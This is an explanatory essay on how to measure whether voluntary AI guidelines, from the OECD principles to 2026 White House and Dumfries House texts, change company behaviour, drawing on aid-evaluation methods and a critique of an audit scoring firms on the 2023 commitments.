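# How to measure whether voluntary AI guidelines change behaviour

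## Voluntary AI guidelines and what counts as a change in behaviour

A voluntary AI guideline is a principle, code, standard or pledge that carries no legal penalty for those who ignore it. Governments, international bodies and charities issue such guidelines, as do companies writing rules for themselves. Some guidelines address developers, which build AI systems. Others address deployers, which use those systems in their own work or products, such as a hospital with a triage tool or a bank that screens loan applications with AI. An organisation that publicly agrees to follow a guideline is a signatory.

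Lawyers classify voluntary AI guidelines of all kinds as "soft law". Mingyan Liu applies the term to both a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and Microsoft's in-house Responsible AI Principles in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Companies that depart from such guidelines risk little beyond their reputation.

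The main guidelines since 2019, with two very recent additions, are these:

- May 2019, the OECD AI Principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted a set of broad values such as transparency and accountability, plus advice to governments. Countries endorse them; companies do not sign.
- July 2023, the White House voluntary commitments. The Biden administration secured them from seven companies, which Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The companies promised, among other things, to "red-team" their models before release (to have testers try to make them misbehave) and to run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.
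- October 2023, the G7 code of conduct. Seven large economies agreed eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI.
- May 2024, the Seoul commitments. At a summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they would treat as intolerable.
- July 2025, the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is optional. The duties in the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies to meet, are not.
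- September 2026, the White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (December reports list SpaceX in xAI's place). "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain; it is President Trump's preferred term.
- December 2026, the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts discussions on international affairs, published ten principles that grew out of an AI meeting King Charles held in Scotland in September.

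These texts differ in how easily anyone could check compliance with them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the 2026 accord: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. Whether a company has hired an auditor is a plain fact. By contrast, the Dumfries House text calls for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), and it is hard to name conduct that would breach that. It is also unclear whose conduct to look at, because the announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), names companies whose people contributed to the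 text, not companies that signed it.

The EU code is hard to assess for a different reason. A company that follows it may be responding to the Act behind it, so the Act alone could explain a change in conduct after July 2025.

### What defenders and critics predict

Defenders of voluntary guidelines first argue that they are fast, since a pledge can take weeks and a statute can take years. A year after the 2023 commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that several people considered voluntary promises a good first step. They said such promises were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how a possible rule works before writing it into law. Liu adds that companies have less reason to fight rules they helped write. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed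 the latest accord on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as a path toward a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step.

The arguments for voluntary guidelines imply several predictions, though defenders seldom state them. If guidelines work faster than law, signatories should adopt a practice well before any law requires it, and a practice that appears only when a bill nears a vote would count against the claim. If guidelines are flexible, issuers should revise them as the technology changes, and signatories should change what they do in response. If guidelines create shared norms, companies' practices should grow more alike, perhaps even among companies that never signed. And if guidelines are prototypes for law, later statutes should borrow from them.

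That last prediction already has some support. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to publish them. This sequence fits the prediction but doesn't prove it, because California's legislators might have written the same clause without the summit.

Critics expect voluntary guidelines to be symbolic. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, told Transformer in 2024 that companies had put together "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much of the follow-through. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticised the 2023 text as vague about accountability, enforcement and timelines, and warned that it might shrink into a narrow compliance exercise. If these critics are right, companies will produce more documents but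 make the same decisions about training, testing and release. An evaluator could refute this prediction by finding decisions that changed, such as a release that a company delayed or a test that it added and then acted on.

The other criticism is that voluntary commitments delay binding law. Liu warns against letting them replace legislation indefinitely, which she thinks would produce a decade of commitments and no enforceable accountability. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the September terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The history so far gives the critics some support. The summary of *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, records that the Biden administration announced the commitments along with its intent to pursue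 bipartisan legislation. Three years later, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse and the new accord as a stopgap.

The charge that the accord delayed legislation is hard to test. President Trump was resisting calls for new AI rules before the September accord, so the absence of a federal statute afterwards would be weak evidence that the accord was to blame. Better evidence would be legislators or officials citing a guideline as their reason for dropping a bill. Defenders can point out that the accord accepts that codifying its measures in law may eventually make sense, but it sets no date that critics could hold anyone to.

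Both camps could be right, because a pledge might change what six companies do and, in the same year, reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate.

### Adherence, cause and benefit

People who ask whether a guideline "works" may be asking whether an organisation adhered to it, whether the guideline caused that conduct, or whether anyone benefited. Adherence means only that the organisation's conduct matches the guideline, for whatever reason. The answers to these questions can differ, as they did for the bug bounties of 2023.

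Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety efforts for the project AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the White House commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran bounties, but these excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its own safety rules. The companies adhered to the wording of the commitment, but it is doubtful that they fulfilled its purpose. Anyone auditing the commitments, as researchers have since done with a scoring scheme, must first decide whether to judge companies by the wording or the purpose.

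OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before the White House announcement, and Google had been paying outsiders to report security flaws since 2010. Counting every bug bounty that existed in 2024 as an effect of the commitments would therefore credit them with programmes that came before them. The commitments could have caused a narrower change, the extension of those bounties to flaws in the AI models themselves, but Stein-Perlman found that this was missing.

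A bounty might be generous, cover everything, and exist only because of the pledge, yet still help nobody. Outsiders might report only flaws that the company's staff had already found, or the company might pay for the reports but never fix the flaws. Benefit therefore needs separate evidence, which is usually the hardest kind to get because harms that didn't happen leave no record.

### What aid evaluation has to offer

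Development evaluators, who judge whether aid programmes achieve what donors pay for, have faced these questions for decades. Suppose a donor buys mosquito nets for a region with malaria. An evaluator can easily count the nets handed out. It is harder to visit at night and check whether children sleep under them. She can also try to find out whether fewer children fall ill.

Evaluators distinguish outputs from outcomes. An output is what a programme directly produces, such as bed nets given to people. An outcome is the change in behaviour that follows, such as more children sleeping under nets. With an AI guideline, a safety policy on a company's website is an output. If the company then holds back a model because a test result exceeded the policy's limit, that is an outcome.

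When a programme provides nets, some families would have bought them anyway. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe it, so an evaluator can only estimate it, for instance from similar villages that the programme did not reach. Additionality is the part of the good conduct that would not have occurred otherwise. For a guideline, it is the adherence that would not have occurred if nobody had issued it.

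Aid and AI pledges share weak enforcement as well as vocabulary. A donor can threaten to withhold the next payment, but it can seldom compel a foreign ministry to do anything, and its own staff may want the payments to continue. The signatories of the 2026 accord face even less pressure. Duball found no enforcement mechanism, only Trump's description of the deal as "morally binding".

Data are also poor in both cases. Rural clinics may keep thin records, and often nobody surveyed the villages before the programme began. In AI the records probably exist, but the companies hold them. Fergusson complained in 2024 that outsiders knew neither what the companies' red teams were testing for nor what they had found.

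Who writes the report also matters. The agency that ran an aid project commonly writes the account of how it went, and its next grant may depend on that account. Similarly, a developer writes its own safety report for readers who include its customers and investors. External auditors may help. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord's six signatories have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026.

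The comparison with aid is imperfect. A net programme may reach thousands of villages, enough to compare some with others, but the accord has only six signatories. Aid also gives people something they may not be able to afford, whereas a guideline is only a request. And companies often help write the guidelines. Liu counts this as a strength of soft law because it involves everyone in the process, but it also gives evaluators reason for caution, since people who help write a promise have an incentive to promise what they already do.

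### Four imagined companies

Imagine a guideline with a single request: let outside experts test every new model before release. Four developers sign it.

| | Would have allowed outside testing anyway | Would not have allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Allows outside testing** | Ashdown has hired outside testers for years. It signs and carries on. | Birling used to test only in-house. Having promised in public, its managers now let outsiders in. |
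| **Does not allow it** | Corrie had set aside money for outside testers. Once it has signed, its managers decide that the signature reassures customers well enough, and they spend the money elsewhere. | Dunmore signs, puts the pledge on its website and goes on testing in-house. |

The guideline changed nothing at Ashdown or Dunmore, although one adheres to it and the other does not. It helped at Birling but did harm at Corrie. A pledge can do harm if it reassures the public and so takes away a reason to act.

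Now suppose there are twenty signatories: nine like Ashdown, five like Birling, one like Corrie and five like Dunmore. An auditor who visits them all finds that fourteen, or 70%, allow outside testing. Without the guideline, the nine like Ashdown and the one like Corrie would have allowed it, making ten. The effect of the guideline, the difference between actual conduct and conduct without it, is therefore four companies, or 20 percentage points. Additionality is five, because it counts the companies like Birling but does not subtract the one like Corrie.

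In symbols, let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the numbers of Ashdowns, Birlings, Corries and Dunmores. Then:

- adherence = *a* + *b*
- adherence without the guideline = *a* + *c*
- effect = (*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *c*) = *b* − *c*

The auditor can see which row of the table a company is in but not which column. The visits show only that fourteen companies adhere and six do not. If the fourteen are all Birlings and the six all Dunmores, the effect is +14. If the fourteen are all Ashdowns and the six all Corries, the effect is −6. An adherence rate of 70% is therefore compatible with any effect from −6 to +14.

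Asking the companies is of limited help. Ashdown's managers may credit the pledge to please the government that asked for it, and Birling's may insist they had planned outside tests all along.

The table also leaves out differences of degree. A company that made the pledge might give outside testers two weeks with a new model, when it would otherwise have given them two days. The pledge's effect is then twelve more days of testing, which an evaluator would miss by recording only whether the company allows outside testing.

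## The steps from a written guideline to changed conduct

Birling, the imagined company that began letting in outside testers after signing a pledge, must have taken several steps to do so. Someone who schedules releases had to know about the pledge, someone needed the power to act on it, and someone had to pay the testers. Evaluators list such steps in advance in a theory of change, an account of how an intervention should produce its result. They can then check each step separately and, if a guideline changes nothing, see which step failed.

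In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, the New York University economist Julia Lane (2026) sketches a theory of change for AI standards with five links. Inputs are what a standards committee starts with, such as experts' time and existing research. Activities are the committee's consulting and drafting, and the output is the standard it publishes. The main outcome is adoption, when organisations put the standard to use. Goals are longer-term and include faster innovation and trustworthy AI systems.

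A standards body controls the first three links (inputs, activities and outputs), and other people decide the last two. Lane warns that counting the first three is not enough to measure impact, yet people often treat writing a standard as an end in itself. An earlier draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024), quoted NIST's observation that most standards bodies "do not track the impact of their standards once completed". A government that announces a signed AI pledge has likewise reached only the third link.

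This scheme may not carry over to pledges, because Lane writes only about documents that a recognised body has approved by consensus. That leaves out the White House accord and companies' own principles. She also says that nobody has yet applied the approach to standards of any kind, including AI standards, although evaluators have tested it thoroughly in development aid and medicine.

Adoption also means something different for a pledge than for a standard. Anyone may adopt a standard without telling whoever wrote it, so Lane suggests looking for evidence such as downloads, citations, surveys of likely users and published material that matches what the standard prescribes. The signatories of a pledge are already known, and the evaluator has to find out whether they acted on it.

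### Six channels of influence

The five links do not explain why a published text would lead anyone to act. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) recommends writing down the mechanism, the assumptions behind it, the risks and the wider context. It covers AI systems that public bodies use, but the advice suits guidelines too. A guideline without penalties could change conduct through at least six channels: awareness, the authority of internal staff, reputation, buyers, imitation and the prospect of law.

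The simplest channel is awareness. A hospital that buys a triage tool may not know that it should test the tool on its own patients, and could learn this from a guideline. If that happens, a survey should find staff who can say what the guideline recommends, and the hospital's procedures should change after they learn of it. Lane points out that low adoption has at least two possible causes. Publicity would help if few people have heard of a standard, but not if the standard doesn't suit their work. Awareness matters less for the accord's six signatories, whose chief executives agreed it with the president. Even there, the accord won't change conduct this way if the policy department knows of it but the engineers who prepare a release don't.

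A guideline could also strengthen the position of employees who already want what it recommends. An ethics researcher who has lost an argument about a launch could reopen it by citing the chief executive's public promise. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, give the best available account of how much such people can do. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, five selling mainly to businesses and three running social media. Most of the interviewees were engineers, product managers or researchers.

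These staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may delay a launch or remove a feature. One applied scientist worked at a company with well-defined AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure. The scientist's team joined a major product three months before its launch, and the scientist recalled the instruction as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, a team got a fairness measure into the company's testing platform, but a member said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem.

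Ethics staff were most effective at persuading product teams when they could argue that a current or upcoming law required the change. One interviewee said that a single lawyer could override any amount of executive disagreement by saying so. Ethics staff could also present a problem as a product defect, and they briefly had more freedom during a public crisis. Otherwise they struggled to get changes made. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix had no legal benefit and hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

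A voluntary pledge is not among the three arguments. This is only moderate evidence against the channel, because the interviews ended in the month the White House announced its 2023 commitments. The interviews also cover only one side of the dispute, because Ahlawat and colleagues did not set out to interview the product teams that overruled the ethics staff.

The same study also describes some successes. At the companies with the most settled practices, a product had to pass several reviews before release, and particular people had to approve it. Some of these reviews had started as optional and became compulsory once senior managers backed them. If a pledge gives internal staff more authority, release records should show that reviewers delayed or altered more releases after the signature than before. This channel fails when a product team can ignore the reviewers, or when the company dismisses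 them. Several interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs shortly before or after the study, and one interviewee said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight".

Reputation puts outside pressure on a company, which can lose face by breaking a promise if somebody notices and cares. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House in September about the need to build public confidence in AI. Evidence that this pressure works would be a complaint about a particular breach, followed by a correction. Publicity may come late. Some people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said the company already knew about faults that filled the news after a launch but had not made fixing them a priority.

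This channel fails if the public rewards the announcement instead of the conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns that a pledge can create the illusion of significant action at a company that changes nothing. The channel also fails if companies can change the standard they are held to. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the leading AI laboratories define safety themselves, judge whether they have achieved it, and revise their commitments unilaterally. The same paper credits them with building red-teaming programmes and other safeguards beyond what any law required. Legal duty cannot explain those safeguards, but a wish to sell dependable products could explain them as easily as a guideline could.

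Buyers can penalise developers for ignoring a voluntary guideline. If a bank buys models only from developers that follow a certain code, a developer that ignores the code loses the sale. Evidence of this pressure can be found in contract clauses, tender questions and certificates. Lane mentions counting the products that testers have certified to a standard and the laboratories accredited to test them. The pressure is weaker where a guideline protects people other than the buyer, because buyers mostly pay for what affects them. A bank will care a great deal whether a model leaks its clients' data, but perhaps very little whether it helps a stranger write a virus.

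Companies also imitate each other. A practice may spread because staff change jobs, because customers start to expect it, or because nobody wants to be the only developer without a safety policy. An evaluator would look for a practice that starts at one company and then appears at others, including some that never signed. Imitation fails when rivals can't see the hard part of a practice. They can quickly copy the format of a safety policy, and some will adopt one for show, but they can't see how often its owner has held back a model because of it. If companies that didn't sign copy those that did, comparing the two groups will underestimate the guideline's effect, because the guideline has influenced both.

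The last channel is the prospect of law. A company may follow a voluntary text now because it expects the text to become compulsory later, and the interviews suggest that this is a strong motive. After the September accord, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine. If companies act for this reason, their preparations should speed up as a bill advances and slow down when it fails, and their internal papers should mention the expected rule. This channel will probably have little effect on compliance with the Dumfries House Principles, since the Ditchley Foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

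A guideline can also fail to change conduct after it becomes law. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on studies of privacy and anti-discrimination law in which companies responded to vague rules by designing their own procedures, and courts came to accept the existence of those procedures as proof of compliance. If a voluntary AI guideline became law, companies might likewise produce the paperwork and change little else.

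### The text, the signature or the attention

An evaluation has to define the intervention, and Lane's two versions define it differently. The 2024 draft was about the impact of AI standards, but she limited the 2026 report to the impact of developing them. If developing the standard is the intervention, then the meetings count as well as the document, and engineers who spend two years arguing over a definition may change how they work before anyone publishes it.

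A voluntary AI guideline has at least three parts that could change conduct: the text, the signatures and the public attention. For the accord, all three came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump received the companies at the White House and published the document with their six signatures, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount. The Dumfries House Principles received royal attention and a reception at Buckingham Palace but had no signatories. NIST's risk management framework is a text that organisations can use without signing anything.

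Suppose all six signatories of the accord hire outside auditors and then change how they test models. To measure the effect of signing, an evaluator would compare them with developers that read the accord but didn't sign. To measure the effect of the text, she would need developers that never saw it, and there may be none because the text is public. To measure the effect of attention, she might look at what companies did after other presidential meetings on AI, regardless of what document each produced. The practical advice also depends on the cause. If attention caused the change, it should fade as the news moves on, and improving the wording would not help.

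Signing is the easiest step to study because it has a date and a list of names. It is also the narrowest, since awareness of the guideline and imitation can affect companies that never sign. An evaluator who studies signing should say that she is measuring only its added effect, which may be small even if the guideline as a whole had a large effect.

She also has to say what the alternative was. Lane notes that the right comparison for a standard may be a different standard rather than no standard. Four of the accord's six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, were among the first seven companies to make the 2023 commitments. They would still have had those commitments without the accord, so an evaluation of the accord can only measure what it added to them.

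### Checking whether an evaluation is possible

Before paying for a full evaluation, aid agencies often commission an evaluability assessment, a short study of whether a credible evaluation of the programme is possible. American evaluators developed the method to avoid wasting money on programmes too poorly designed or carried out to produce a measurable change, according to What Works Scotland's *Evaluability Assessment*. *Planning Evaluability Assessments* (2013), which Rick Davies wrote for DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, reviews 133 documents about the method.

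Davies calls a programme evaluable in principle if its design is clear enough to test, with definite goals and a plausible account of how it will reach them, and evaluable in practice if the data exist or someone can collect them. He also checks whether anyone would use the results. The failures he cites show why these checks are needed. In the 1970s the American evaluator Joseph Wholey found programmes whose goals existed only on paper, and in 2012 another evaluator, Ruben, judged two thirds of the evaluations of Dutch private-sector aid programmes unusable. Ruben's reasons included vague objectives, missing indicators and no data from before the programme began.

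AI guidelines can fail either test. The Dumfries House call for AI that is honest by design fails in principle, because hardly any conduct would clearly breach it. A promise to let outsiders test a model before release is much clearer, but it may fail in practice if the company keeps the test records to itself. The accord's promise to hire external auditors by a certain date does better on both tests, but only on whether the auditors are hired.

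Davies found that political pressure and deadlines often leave aid projects with incomplete designs, and governments that want an AI announcement face similar pressures. He thinks the check should come late if the aim is the most up-to-date picture, and early if the aim is to improve the design. For a guideline, an early check would come before the signing, when a negotiator could still replace "appropriate testing" with a specific number of days of testing. DFID's checks, done as desk studies, took about five days and cost £4,000 on average. Evidence that the check improves later evaluations is limited, but at that price even a small improvement would justify it.

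A full evaluation may be impossible. Lane says the likely reasons are too few cases, too many other influences, or cases that are too similar. Any of these could rule one out for an accord with six signatories, all American companies under the same public pressure. She thinks the theory of change is still useful in such situations for learning how an intervention works and under what conditions.

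One of the most common faults, and an avoidable one, is a missing baseline, which is a record of the situation before the intervention starts. The UK government advises evaluators to plan the baseline early, look first for data that somebody already collects, and reconstruct what they can afterwards. If collecting everything would cost too much, they should choose the few facts that matter most. They should also record exactly what "business as usual" involved. Difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among signatories, needs a baseline for both groups.

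New activities are especially hard to evaluate because there may be nothing to compare them with. A developer that has never had an external safety auditor has a baseline of zero auditors, but it may have had consultants who did half of an auditor's work. An evaluator who records only the zero will exaggerate the change.

For a pledge, the baseline should also date from before the signing. Companies know what they are about to promise while they negotiate, and they may start early or hold back an improvement so that they can announce it with the pledge. An evaluator who begins work on the accord in December 2026 is too late to measure that baseline directly, but she can reconstruct part of it from dated contracts, old safety reports and job advertisements. Stan reports that the signatories have set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, so she can also record current practice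 before then.

### External red-teaming, link by link

Suppose a company promises to allow external red-teaming (attack tests by outsiders) before every release. The table follows this promise from the first meeting to the public benefit and gives one fact at each step that an evaluator could check. The outcome has several rows because most of the possible failures occur at that stage.

| Link | What should happen | Observable fact |
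|---|---|---|
| Input | The issuer finds people who know how to attack a model | The list of experts it consulted |
| Activity | Officials and companies negotiate the wording | A dated draft that mentions outside testers |
| Output | The issuer publishes the promise and the company signs | The signed text |
| Outcome: awareness | Staff who schedule releases know about the promise | An entry for outside testing in the release checklist |
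| Outcome: authority | Somebody can stop a release until the tests are done | A named approver's decision in the release record |
| Outcome: hiring | The company engages outside testers | A contract dated before the release |
| Outcome: access | Testers get the model that the public will get, with time to work | Access logs that show the version and the number of days |
| Outcome: findings | Testers tell the company what they found | A report delivered before the release |
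| Outcome: response | The company repairs the faults or postpones the release | The result of a second test on each fault |
| Goal | The released model is harder to misuse | The success rate of a new team of attackers |

The authority row applies when the promise takes effect through the company's own staff. If customers enforce it instead, the relevant evidence is a sales contract that requires the testers' report.

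Small losses at each step add up to a large one. Suppose 100 companies sign, and 90% of those that reach each of the six outcome rows get through it. About 53 companies (100 × 0.9⁶) then repair their faults or postpone the release, so nearly half of the promises fail.

The access row needs particular care because testers may not be given the same product that users receive. One person whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that product teams hadn't given ethics staff an interface that matched the users' version, so staff could only audit the product by writing scripts to scrape data from it. If a company's own employees can have this problem, outsiders can too, and a press release about "external testing" would still be accurate.

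Interviewees described quick patches that hid a problem without removing its cause. Before a public demonstration, one company added a list of blocked terms, which broke other systems. A patch of this kind would probably pass a second test that only repeated the original attack, so testers checking a company's response should vary the attack.

Dates help show whether the promise caused any of this. If the contract with the testers is three years older than the signature, the company resembles Ashdown, which had used outside testers all along. If the contract is new, the promise may have led to it, and the evaluator can check whether the checklist entry and the approver's new powers came first, as the theory of change predicts. A company that hired its testers before anyone in the release team had heard of the promise probably had some other reason for hiring them.

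## Turning a commitment into scored indicators

Checking whether one imagined company had kept one promise, to allow external red-teaming, took ten observable facts. The 2023 White House commitments contain eight promises. Seven companies signed first, eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. To compare all sixteen, an evaluator has to choose indicators, which are observable facts that stand for something she can't observe directly, and score every company on each one.

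Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the commitments into scored indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first comprehensive audit of them.

### From eight promises to 480 scores

The three-page White House text gives no test for whether a company has kept a commitment. The auditors therefore split each commitment into its separate requests, kept the original wording, and turned each request into a yes-or-no question. The seventh commitment, on societal risks, became four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, take steps to advance privacy, and take steps to protect children? The eight commitments yielded 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment.

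For each company, the auditors then collected blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. They also used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search engine, about what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and they read the pages it linked to. They accepted only material that the company had published by 31 December 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

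Two of the four authors then independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator (16 × 30), each giving a source and a quotation for every score. A 1 meant that the search had found enough public documentation to show that the company satisfied the indicator, and a 0 meant that it had not. All four authors settled disagreements between the two scorers by discussion.

The researchers wrote the detailed criteria as disagreements exposed gaps in the wording. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to name such a team and publish something suggesting that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Some criteria are strict. A bug bounty does not count as external red-teaming, and general cybersecurity practices do not count as protection for a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy to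 run the model.

The auditors acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring loses information. They chose it because narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgement and because a scorer with only two options can concentrate on the line between them. They add that many small yes-or-no questions can add up to a finer scale, and that anyone who dislikes their criteria can rescore the companies from the evidence the auditors released. But the scale captures a difference only if some question covers it. Three indicators cover red-teaming, and none of them covers how long the testers had.

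The decision to use only public documents is more contentious, because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. The auditors still thought it fair, since the companies had made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score through what it chose to publish. This rule is reasonable for ranking companies even-handedly but worse for finding out what they do, because the evidence a company cannot control is often the most informative.

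### What the companies scored

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Early signatories generally scored higher than late ones.

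The averages differ even more between commitments than between those two groups of companies:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
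| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Some of the variation has an obvious commercial explanation. All sixteen companies published a description of what their models can do, which also advertises the models, but only five published the results of adversarial tests. Other indicators hardly separate the companies. All sixteen earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, and none earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology.

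### How far two scorers agreed

Before the discussions, the two scorers gave the same answer on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, which the auditors describe as substantial agreement. Raw agreement overstates how consistent any two scorers are, because some matches happen by chance. Two people who tossed a coin for every answer would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieve:

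κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an example from the same work, two raters agree on 90 of 100 items. Each passes 90 items and fails ten, so they would agree on 82% of the items by chance alone, and kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

The following calculation for the audit is ours, not the auditors'. After the discussions, companies had 256 of the 480 possible points, or 53.3%. Suppose each scorer had awarded points at that rate in the first round.

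- Both would award the point by chance in 0.533 × 0.533 = 28.4% of cases.
- Both would refuse it by chance in 0.467 × 0.467 = 21.8% of cases.
- Expected agreement is therefore 50.2%.
- κ = (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51.

The assumed rate has little effect on kappa. If both scorers had awarded points at any common rate between 40% and 60%, kappa would lie between 0.49 and 0.51.

Statisticians often label kappas with bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems after their training, uses these bands to label its own kappas of 0.53 "moderate" and 0.74 "substantial". The audit's 0.51 is also moderate. In *Beyond Training* two raters scored only seven items, so a single changed rating could move kappa by about 0.13. With the audit's 480 items, a single change moves it by about 0.004, so at least the audit's figure is not an artifact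 of a small sample.

The scorers reached moderate agreement, differing on 117 company-indicator pairs, nearly a quarter of the total. Depending on how they resolved these differences in discussion, the overall average could have fallen anywhere within a 24-percentage-point range. Each company had about seven disputed indicators on average, and Google and Microsoft are one point apart, so the order of companies next to each other in the ranking is unreliable. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is reliable enough.

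The auditors attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous commitments and to uneven detail in companies' documents. They found all four indicators from the seventh commitment hard to judge, since it is unclear, for example, what counts as advancing privacy, and they questioned whether promises this general mean anything. The finished criteria may have resolved some of these problems. Giving them to two new scorers who took no part in writing them would test this.

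### What a point stands for

Two scorers could agree on everything and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture, which here is adherence. The score captures published evidence of adherence, so an organisation that adheres can score low and one that doesn't can score high.

Salesforce says it ran 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it scored 0 for internal red-teaming because nothing it published showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Stability AI also scored 0 because it did not distinguish between internal and external testers. IBM earned the point for publishing the results of adversarial tests but none for red-teaming itself. A score of 0 may therefore mean that a company did nothing, did something but did not disclose it, or described it in a way that did not meet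 the scoring criteria.

Points can also be too easy to earn. Stability AI got the external red-teaming point for taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. This falls well short of the commitment, which asked for a detailed testing regime for every major release. Salesforce commissioned two external exercises and got no point, because the auditors could not tell how organised they were. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with two American child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The auditors knew this, but they credited a constructive step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere, because judging a company's overall conduct consistently would have been harder.

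The high score for marking AI-made content has a different weakness. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks, but only eight make models that produce audio or images. The auditors passed the other eight by default because they have nothing to mark, and these passes account for 32 of the 256 points in the whole audit. The eight companies that do make such models average about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment, so the ranking of commitments holds. The default passes have a larger effect on individual companies' scores. Salesforce has 15 of 30 points, or 50%, but only 11 of 26, or 42%, without the four indicators that don't apply to it.

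Leaving out indicators that do not apply to a company is usually the best available rule. Awarding the point credits the company for something it never did, and refusing it makes the company look as if it broke a promise. To avoid the problem, the auditors recommend that governments write commitments for particular companies or roles, so that no company signs a promise about model weights it doesn't have.

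The search also went back to the start of 2023, months before the first signatures, so a practice that predated the commitment, such as OpenAI's bug bounty, could earn a point. The 53.3% therefore measures adherence, not whether the commitment changed behaviour.

### Eleven zeros and two averages

The average score for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. Eleven companies scored zero in both accounts, and no company got full marks, according to the results section.

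The average of 22.9% cannot be right if eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none earned full marks. With three indicators each, the companies could earn 48 points in total, and an average of 22.9% would require 11. The five companies that scored could have earned at most two points each, for a total of 10, or 20.8%. The lower figure matches the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each, which makes eight of 48, or 16.7%.

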